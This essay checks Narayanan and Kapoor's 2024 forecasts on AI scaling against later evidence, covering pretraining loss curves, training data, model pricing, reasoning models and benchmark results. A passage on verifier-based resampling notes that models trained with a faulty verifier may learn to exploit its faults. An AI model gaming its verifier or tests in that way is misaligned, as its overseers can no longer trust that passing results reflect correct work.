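# Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essays on AI scaling, checked against what followed

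## What did the two essays claim, and what would count against them?

*AI scaling myths* and *Is AI progress slowing down?* are 2024 essays on whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would keep getting more capable as developers made them bigger. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote both with Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, and Benedikt Ströbl joined them for the second. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essays on 27 June and 18 December in AI Snake Oil, a newsletter they used mainly to criticise exaggerated claims about AI and have since renamed AI as Normal Technology.

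The argument is about how language models improve. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which loss falls predictably as model size, training data and training computation increase. Model scaling means increasing all three together.

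Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the best-known early scaling law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, provided developers use the computation optimally. Ten times the computation therefore cuts loss by about 11%. That is a small improvement for so much more computation, but the relationship held across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which is why people trusted it. Two of the paper's caveats matter later: loss must eventually flatten out, and returns diminish if the model grows while the data does not.

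### June 2024: five claims about scaling

On 4 June 2024, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript about artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Definitions of AGI vary, and the one Narayanan and Kapoor mention is AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as any human. Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on trends in computation, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his term for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to act over many steps, and its scaffold is the software around the model that lets it do so.

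Narayanan and Kapoor had drafted most of their essay before Aschenbrenner published his case, but they added a short reply in AI Snake Oil, calling his case "fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation". Much of the essay explains why they distrusted such extrapolation.

Claim 1 is that scaling laws "only quantify the decrease in perplexity", which is "more or less irrelevant to end users". Users care about new abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor find "no empirical regularity" that would make anyone confident that these will keep appearing indefinitely. They soften this in a footnote, saying that abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly, though that is hard for tasks that combine several skills.

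The part about perplexity correctly describes what Kaplan and colleagues measured. The evidence on the part about abilities is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, wobbled, got worse or showed no trend. Those tasks all come from one set of experiments, so 39% is not a general constant. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), citing work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence" in which loss tracks ability across changes in model size and architecture if the pretraining data stays the same. That makes perplexity much more relevant than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. The correspondence is still not a law for new abilities, because knowing that two models with equal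 loss perform alike is not enough to predict what a model will do at a loss that no model has reached.

Claim 2 is that good training data was nearly used up. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that companies were "already using all the readily available data sources". YouTube was the obvious remaining source, but most of its 150 billion minutes of video had little or no usable speech. They estimated that transcripts would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used for its Llama 3 model, even before filtering. They also did not think that developers were using, or could use, synthetic data (text that models generate for training) to increase the volume of training data, only to fill particular gaps in mathematics, code or less common languages. They qualified the claim heavily, however, writing that "There's always more training data", though it would become more expensive.

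Claim 3, the business argument, was that building bigger models "does not seem like a wise business move", even if size unlocked new abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that cost was already limiting adoption more than capability was, especially for agents, which may call a model tens or hundreds of times per task. Developers had stopped disclosing model sizes, so the essay uses prices as a rough guide to size: GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both cheaper and more capable than Claude 3 Opus. Prices are a fairly weak guide, since better hardware and algorithms also lower them. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected training computation to keep growing, because a small model needs more training to match a large one.

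Claim 4 concerns self-play, in which a system produces its own training material by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, without using any human games. A slow, computation-heavy search found good moves, a neural network learned to produce them quickly, and the better network then improved the next round of search. The method works well in Go because the rules determine who has won, which provides a perfect verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a unit test for software or a proof checker for mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor thought self-play might help with code, but expected domains with large gains to be "the exception rather than the rule". The underlying distinction is between verifiable tasks, where people can check success easily and clearly, and open-ended ones such as translation, where deciding what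 counts as success takes judgment.

The boldest claim, claim 5, is that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Under the heading "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation", Narayanan and Kapoor cited processor clock speeds, which stopped climbing in the 2000s once manufacturers found further increases too costly and mostly pointless, and airliner speeds, which stalled in the 1970s when the market came to prefer fuel efficiency. Neither halt could have been predicted from the trendline alone. They also leaned towards the view that language models do little beyond the tasks in their training data, but admitted that the evidence was incomplete.

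### December 2024: four claims after the mood turned

In November 2024, three news reports made the June essay look prescient. The Information reported that OpenAI was changing strategy as improvement in its GPT models slowed. Its report, quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, said that a new model, Orion, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading early advocate of scaling, then said in Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar problems at two more companies in a story that NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. It said that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude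 3.5 Opus beat the older version, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

Most of this came from unnamed people describing models that outsiders could not test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still willing to bet on scaling laws, though he called them "empirical regularities" and said he was not certain.

The industry's attention moved to inference scaling, which means giving a model more computation while it is in use, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. OpenAI had introduced its o1 model in September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. o1 is a reasoning model, a language model that learns to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* explains that such models start with ordinary pretraining and then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for attempts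 that succeed.

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor warned against "excessive pessimism about model scaling" and wrote that "declaring the death of model scaling is premature" (claim 6). They argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, because those had used most of the readily available data, but that nobody had shown that new ideas would fail. One such idea, training on YouTube videos rather than their transcripts, might or might not work. The labs' difficulties could also have been technical and temporary.

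Claim 7 is that industry insiders are "not significantly better informed than the rest of us". The essay gives three reasons: insiders see unreleased models at most a few months early, which helps little with a three-year forecast; academia has as much expertise; and insiders have money at stake. For example, Sutskever had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising funds, and reason to talk it down once he ran a startup with much less capital. The only track record the essay cites is from self-driving cars, where insiders were too optimistic for most of a decade. A single example doesn't establish much, and the essay itself suggests a systematic study of ten years of insiders' predictions.

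Claim 8, the most detailed forecast in either essay, is that inference scaling had plenty of "low-hanging fruit", so short-term progress was "likely to be rapid", but the gains would probably be "unpredictable and unevenly distributed among domains". Narayanan and colleagues expected them mainly in mathematics, coding and similar work, where written-out reasoning helps or a verifier exists. By contrast, a model that does not know the idioms of a rarely written language cannot work them out by reasoning.

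Even a verifier might not be enough. In research now titled *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor had studied systems that keep generating solutions until one passes a verifier. Imperfect unit tests let some wrong answers through, and performance on a coding task began to fall after about ten attempts in many realistic settings. In the essay, they also note that reasoning models worked poorly as agents, but they consider this a fairly simple problem whose solution might bring significant new abilities.

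Claim 9 is that the link between capability and AI's social or economic impact is "extremely weak", and that product development and adoption are the bottlenecks. A food delivery app that works 80% of the time is no use, even if reaching 80% is impressive. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it might take "a decade or more" to build products that made full use of 2024's AI capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor were less confident about technology in December than in June. In June, they accused believers in continued scaling of "a complete misinterpretation of scaling laws". In December, they wrote that it was "impossible to predict whether progress in AI capabilities will slow down" and that reasonable people could disagree about whether it already had. They were more confident in their criticism of insiders. The forecast of rapid gains was tested two days after the December essay was published, when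 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December. The day after the announcement, several major outlets were still running headlines about a slowdown, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*

### Scoring the claims

Nearly all of the nine claims are hedged, and the fair way to score them is to treat each hedge as part of its claim. A claim fails if something it rules out happened by December 2026. It comes true if such a thing had a reasonable chance of happening and did not. If nothing that could plausibly have happened by then would have contradicted the claim, it is too hedged to score, even if it was good advice.

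| Claim | What would count against it | What the hedges leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaling laws predict only perplexity; new abilities follow no law | Researchers reliably forecast new abilities from the loss of smaller models | Someone may find a smoother measure of ability |
| 2. Good data is nearly used up; synthetic data cannot replace it | Pretraining keeps improving on far more data, or synthetic text supplies much of the volume | More data always exists at a higher price |
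| 3. Business pressure favours smaller models | Developers release larger, dearer models and find many buyers | The claim rests on "current market trends" |
| 4. Large gains from self-play are the exception | Training on self-generated, checked attempts brings large gains in most domains | Code may benefit; the essay does not say how many exceptions are too many |
| 5. Scaling alone will not lead to AGI | AGI arrives through scaling alone | The claim has no date, and "scaling" has two meanings |
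| 6. Declaring model scaling dead is premature | Labs try many new ideas for pretraining and all of them fail | Scaling may be over or not |
| 7. Insiders forecast no better than outsiders | Insiders clearly do better on the same dated questions | Insiders may be a few months ahead |
| 8. Inference scaling brings fast, uneven, unpredictable gains | Gains stall, reach writing as much as mathematics, or follow a steady trend | "Likely" and "in general" |
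| 9. Capability is weakly linked to impact | A jump in capability soon brings a comparable jump in output or employment | Almost no product makes full use of any technology |

Growth in models' time horizons is one candidate for a steady trend under claim 8. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Claim 6, which the essay words as "Maybe model scaling is over; maybe not," rules out very little. A successful larger model would confirm it, but two years of disappointing ones would hardly refute it, because the labs would always have ideas left to try.

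The June essay has the same weakness on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the subtitle that scaling will run out and that the question is when, and they answer that there may be "a couple of orders of magnitude" left or "we may already be done". Aschenbrenner expected computation to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, two orders of magnitude would take four years, until mid-2028. The June essay is therefore compatible both with an immediate stop and with all the growth in computation that Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast required. Narayanan and Kapoor end their December essay by criticizing insiders' "conveniently vague predictions", and they should have noticed that the same criticism applies to their June estimate.

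Checking Claim 5 requires deciding what "scaling" means. The narrow reading is bigger pretraining runs. This is the more natural reading of the June essay, which names three axes of scaling (dataset size, model size and training compute). The December essay also distinguishes model scaling from reasoning models. ARC Prize uses the word in much the same way in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which argues that o3 had made a real advance on a test of learning unfamiliar tasks and that training "a bigger version on more data" could not have produced it.

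On the broad reading, scaling means more computation of any kind, including reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning. OpenAI reported that o1 improved steadily with more of both. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he still held his 2017 hypothesis, the "Big Blob of Compute", and that it "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". The June essay's wording is also imprecise, since reinforcement learning uses training compute too.

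The narrow reading makes claim 5 very hard to refute. Leading developers now routinely add reinforcement learning to pretraining, so if they built AGI tomorrow, nobody could attribute it to pretraining alone, and the claim would stand. The broad reading makes the claim a real forecast, because AGI built from known methods and much more computation would refute it. Aschenbrenner was clearly arguing for something at least that broad, so if the claim were right only in the narrow sense, most of the disagreement with him would remain.

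## Did training larger models stop paying off?

OpenAI's progress from larger pretraining runs, the narrow sense of scaling, slumped for about two years and then recovered. In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had given two reasons to expect a slump: developers were short of data, and customers did not want to pay for larger models.

### The data supply

Their YouTube estimate is easy to rework. At roughly 150 spoken words a minute, YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video would hold about 22 trillion words if every minute were speech. English takes about four tokens for every three words, so that would be about 30 trillion tokens, twice what Meta used for Llama 3. Most of YouTube is not speech. If a fifth of it were, transcripts would supply 6 trillion tokens. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that removing duplicates and poor text would cut the total by at least 90%, which would leave at most 0.6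 trillion tokens, or 4% of Llama 3's data.

The one-fifth and the factor of ten are both guesses, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even the upper limit, which is impossible to reach, would only triple Llama 3's training data, and the optimists Narayanan and Kapoor were answering hoped for ten or a hundred times more.

The estimate leaves out how much more a developer can get from text it already has. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Six years of better data cut the computation needed to match the old score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for six years of better model design. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens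 from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the later collections started from scrapes of the whole internet and trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

These models were tiny, trained with roughly a millionth of the computation used for GPT-4, and Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps large models less. A strict filter leaves less text, so the developer has to train on the same text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, messier collection.

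Synthetic data is the other way to get more training data, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that it could add volume. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, has since used it for nearly that purpose. It wrote in its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 that it used a model to reword valuable passages so that it could train on new versions instead of repeating the originals. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the big labs use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a training set without making the model worse. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many tokens they train on or how many of those are synthetic. Claim 2 therefore can't be scored as a whole. The YouTube estimate holds up, but the doubt about synthetic data looks too strong.

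### Bigger models and their prices

GPT-4.5 was the best early test of claim 3, that building bigger models was bad business. OpenAI released it, the model called Orion in The Information's report, in February 2025 as its largest yet. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, thirty and fifteen times the price of GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. It pointed customers to GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper and which OpenAI said was similar or better at many tasks.

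The training run had worked. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for training models, OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code kept out of the training data, because models had seen too many of the public benchmark questions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 was about level with GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, on that measure. So OpenAI had a model that predicted text much better than its predecessors, but few customers wanted it at the price. According to Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, scaling still worked inside the labs, but average users noticed less and less of the benefit, which made launching the next size of model "a strategic gamble".

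Download habits also fit the claim. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that people downloaded mid-sized models even when the same provider offered larger, more capable ones for free. Patel and Han report that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as would make the best use of training computation for models of that size. Developers do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this combination of limited model size and growing training computation.

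The market had changed by 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, cost about five times as much as Anthropic's previous top model. A price gap that wide suggests a much larger model, by the June 2024 essay's rule of thumb. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June 2026, which is hard to explain if customers still cared more about cost than capability. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from these models, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5. Claim 3 looks right for about a year and a half and doubtful after that, which is a fair result for Narayanan and Kapoor because they based it on "current market trends".

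### The loss record

For most of this period, outsiders had to judge pretraining from leaks and prices. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. A base model has finished pretraining but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

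METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

The fall in perplexity that these numbers imply depends on which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads it as the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice. If so, perplexity fell by 2.2% a year before the break (1 − e^−0.022) and by 14.4% a year after it (1 − e^−0.156). With base-2 logarithms, the figures would be 1.5% and 10%. Either way, the ratio between the two slopes is about seven, though it depends on how the lines are drawn. METR has since given a range of four to ten, according to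 Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. By these figures, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, mostly the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

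Part of the flatness may be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The new one tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to guess, so without a correction GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they are. That could hide progress made in 2024, but it could not cause a sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

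Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports that METR gives the same caution.

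### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

The candidates are larger runs, better methods and a delayed catch-up.

Steady growth in computation can't fully explain the break. Under a power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, multiplying computation by a given factor always cuts loss by the same proportion. If OpenAI had been tripling the computation in its pretraining runs every year, it would have had to multiply it by 3^7, or about 2,200, every year to make loss fall seven times faster. Nobody can build data centres that fast. So if larger runs explain the break, OpenAI must already have had computation that it had not managed to use.

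A LessWrong commenter argues roughly this (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). gw starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, very close to METR's break, OpenAI had a new base model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, by gw's estimate. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and then used the hardware it had accumulated. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and says METR should have included it, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

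Better methods could also have caused the faster fall without any backlog. Patel and Han's results make improved data a plausible source, and they cite a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could speed up this work, since much of it consists of training on different data and seeing what helps. If that had already begun by early 2026, the faster fall could continue, whereas a catch-up would end once the backlog was used up.

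Better methods would support the December essay's view that scaling needed new ideas, while larger runs on the old recipe would count against it. A catch-up falls in between. To the extent that OpenAI was repairing failed runs, its troubles were technical and temporary, a possibility the essay had also allowed for. To the extent that Spud depended on two years of research, it did need new ideas, though fairly mundane ones.

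The catch-up seems the best of the three explanations, mainly because Anthropic's loss should also have flattened if the readily available text had run out for everyone at GPT-4's level. However, Anthropic may have found the necessary new ideas sooner. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question. Computation would explain the fall if the 2026 models lay on the same line as the old ones, while methods or data would explain it if they lay well below that line.

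Claim 6 can be judged without that chart. People who declared model scaling dead in late 2024 were wrong under all three explanations, so the December warning was good advice.

### Is perplexity irrelevant to users?

Pachocki published the figures to argue that labs could use perplexity as a shared measure when agreeing on limits to how fast they advance. Pachocki sees most AI techniques as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent here, because the higher the probability a model gives to the text that comes next, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. A model can only keep improving its predictions by learning more of the structure behind the text. On this view, perplexity measures the intelligence underlying everything users eventually see, so it is far from "more or less irrelevant".

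Du (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted their performance regardless of model size or the amount of data. On some tasks, though, models did no better than random guessing until loss fell below a threshold. A developer who has not yet reached such a threshold would have trouble knowing it exists, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's original complaint. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded similarly to OpenAI's chart, writing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

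Kaplan is more reserved than Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game a limit on loss, and that it would push them towards still more reinforcement learning.

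A limit on pretraining perplexity can be gamed. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support Pachocki's proposal as one limit among several. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between labs.

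OpenAI's history suggests that loss is a poor measure of what users get. Loss broke trend in 2026, but two indices that combine many benchmarks, Epoch AI's and METR's, did not. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, said they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well the base model predicts text. Both indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher by using the extra tokens better while its loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time, which could keep the indices on trend even when loss departs from it. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, according to Techkoll.

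The earlier years fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's models was hardly changing. OpenAI's models therefore became much better for users over two years with little improvement in perplexity, and when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had lower perplexity, few users wanted to pay for it.

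The core of claim 1 has held up, because researchers still can't predict from loss which new abilities a larger model will have. The phrase about irrelevance was still an overstatement, since developers can learn a good deal from loss about the base model they build on.

### What the insiders knew

Before late 2024, most prominent insiders rejected the idea that deep learning was hitting a wall. In a 2025 commentary for Fortune, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of scaling, recalls how Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and Meta's Yann LeCun ridiculed his suggestion that it was. Musk was still sharing a meme about it in June 2024.

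Ilya Sutskever was the most important person to change his mind about scaling. A month after his remarks to Reuters about a plateau, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet, which is essentially claim 2. Amodei and Altman did not change their minds, and Altman posted that there was no wall. A year later, Oriol Vinyals of Google said that the step from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any the company had seen, with no walls in sight.

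The loss curves support Sutskever's description of the situation at the time better than his forecast. Pretraining had stalled at OpenAI, which he had left that May, as The Information's anonymous sources said. But Anthropic's loss was still falling, and OpenAI's fell quickly once it had fixed its training. Amodei was more accurate than either Sutskever or Altman. Altman was right about the eventual outcome, but OpenAI's figures at the time gave him less reason for confidence than his post implied.

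Outsiders were also divided. Marcus told TIME in 2024 that "Now it seems like we are stuck", and turned out to be wrong about pretraining within about a year and a half. Raschka, who also works outside the big labs, said throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing and had merely become boring. Since both sides included insiders and outsiders, these few cases don't suggest that people at labs made better forecasts, which is consistent with claim 7.

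However, part of the reasoning behind claim 7 now looks weaker. Besides the early access to models that *Is AI progress slowing down?* mentions, OpenAI's staff had a consistent series of loss measurements going back to GPT-3.5, none of which the public saw until November 2026. Staff could see the stall while outsiders were still arguing over whether there was one. They were much better informed about the present, but nobody has yet tested whether that helped them predict the future by asking insiders and outsiders the same dated questions.

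## Did letting models reason for longer work, and on which problems?

Letting models reason for longer brought large gains within months, mostly in mathematics and code, as predicted in claim 8. The gains were easier to forecast than Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor expected, and continued at levels of computation that the three had doubted would help with real problems.

### Two ways to spend more computation

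A developer can train a model to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1, or have an unchanged model attempt the same problem many times and keep an attempt that passes some test.

OpenAI published results for both methods on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came with a single attempt.

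Making many attempts works only as well as the verifier that chooses among them. Ströbl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which they first called "Inference Scaling fLaws". Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the verifier passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt then produces a right answer that passes with probability p and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. If neither happens, the system tries again with the same odds. The answer it finally accepts is right with probability

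p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers and the model is right 10% of the time, 69% of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the figure drops to 17%. For 90% of the weaker model's accepted answers to be right, the verifier could pass only about one wrong answer in 900.

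The experiments used two collections of short programming exercises. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and a larger set of hidden tests showed which programs worked. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When a wrong program also harmed the user, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero. Extra attempts can do harm because models solve the easy exercises early, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

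None of this applies to a perfect verifier such as a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof, so f is zero. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of finding one in 10,000 attempts. The analysis also leaves out the training that produced o1, which turned out to matter more than repeated attempts. The paper does warn that if developers select training examples with a faulty verifier, models may learn to exploit its faults.

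### What o1 and o3 scored

In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted how much language models could do beyond their training data, partly because the models did poorly on benchmarks that test learning unseen tasks. ARC-AGI is the best-known of these benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored 5%, and o1's scores were only modest despite its AIME results.

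The preview of o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, and gained about five points for each tenfold increase. At the prices ARC Prize adopted a year after the announcement, the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. Earlier estimates for the larger run rose from about $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000 in spring 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

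OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so its score is weaker evidence about unseen tasks. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model that OpenAI had not trained directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it often returned no answer.

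The released o3 still did about ten times better than GPT-4o, so the June essay's evidence was out of date within a year. But o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, at a cost of $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle. People with no special training can solve these puzzles, and at least two testers solved each one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

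The scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, also fell after the announcement. The preview scored 25.2%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). In April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, a better scaffold or a different subset of the problems. Epoch AI also acknowledged, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

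The released o3 scored 95.2% on the 2024 AIME exams and 98.4% on the 2025 ones, but it could run Python code, so these scores aren't comparable with o1's 74%.

The released model is the better test of claim 8, since people could use it. Even its lower scores were large improvements, and they came four months after Narayanan and colleagues forecast rapid progress.

### Were the gains unpredictable?

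*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of expert-level questions from many disciplines, on which the best model at the time scored 8%. In April 2025, o3 scored 20% without tools and 25% with them, according to the technology site Beebom. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Some of the latest improvement probably came from better pretraining rather than longer reasoning.

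METR's time horizons are a better test of predictability because they put models from different years on one scale. In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

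A forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling trend over those 20 months would have expected about six hours (50 minutes × 2^(20/7)), compared with almost 27 hours if they had assumed a doubling every four months (50 minutes × 2^5). Growth was therefore regular, but a forecaster had to notice that it had sped up.

In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The January guess now looks close, though METR has since moved to new and harder tasks.

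The estimates for individual models are rough, but the trend is more reliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tasks had become too easy and few were that long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

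So "unpredictable" was the wrong word for software work, which makes up most of what METR measures. We can't predict from the trend which particular tasks a model will fail, but that was also true of model scaling, which the essay was comparing with inference scaling.

### CORE-Bench

Narayanan and colleagues' own benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent given the code and data from a published paper can install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. In December 2024, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, and scored 38%. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, the score was 24%. These tests had a cost limit of $4. On a small sample with a $10 limit, the larger o1-preview scored only 10%.

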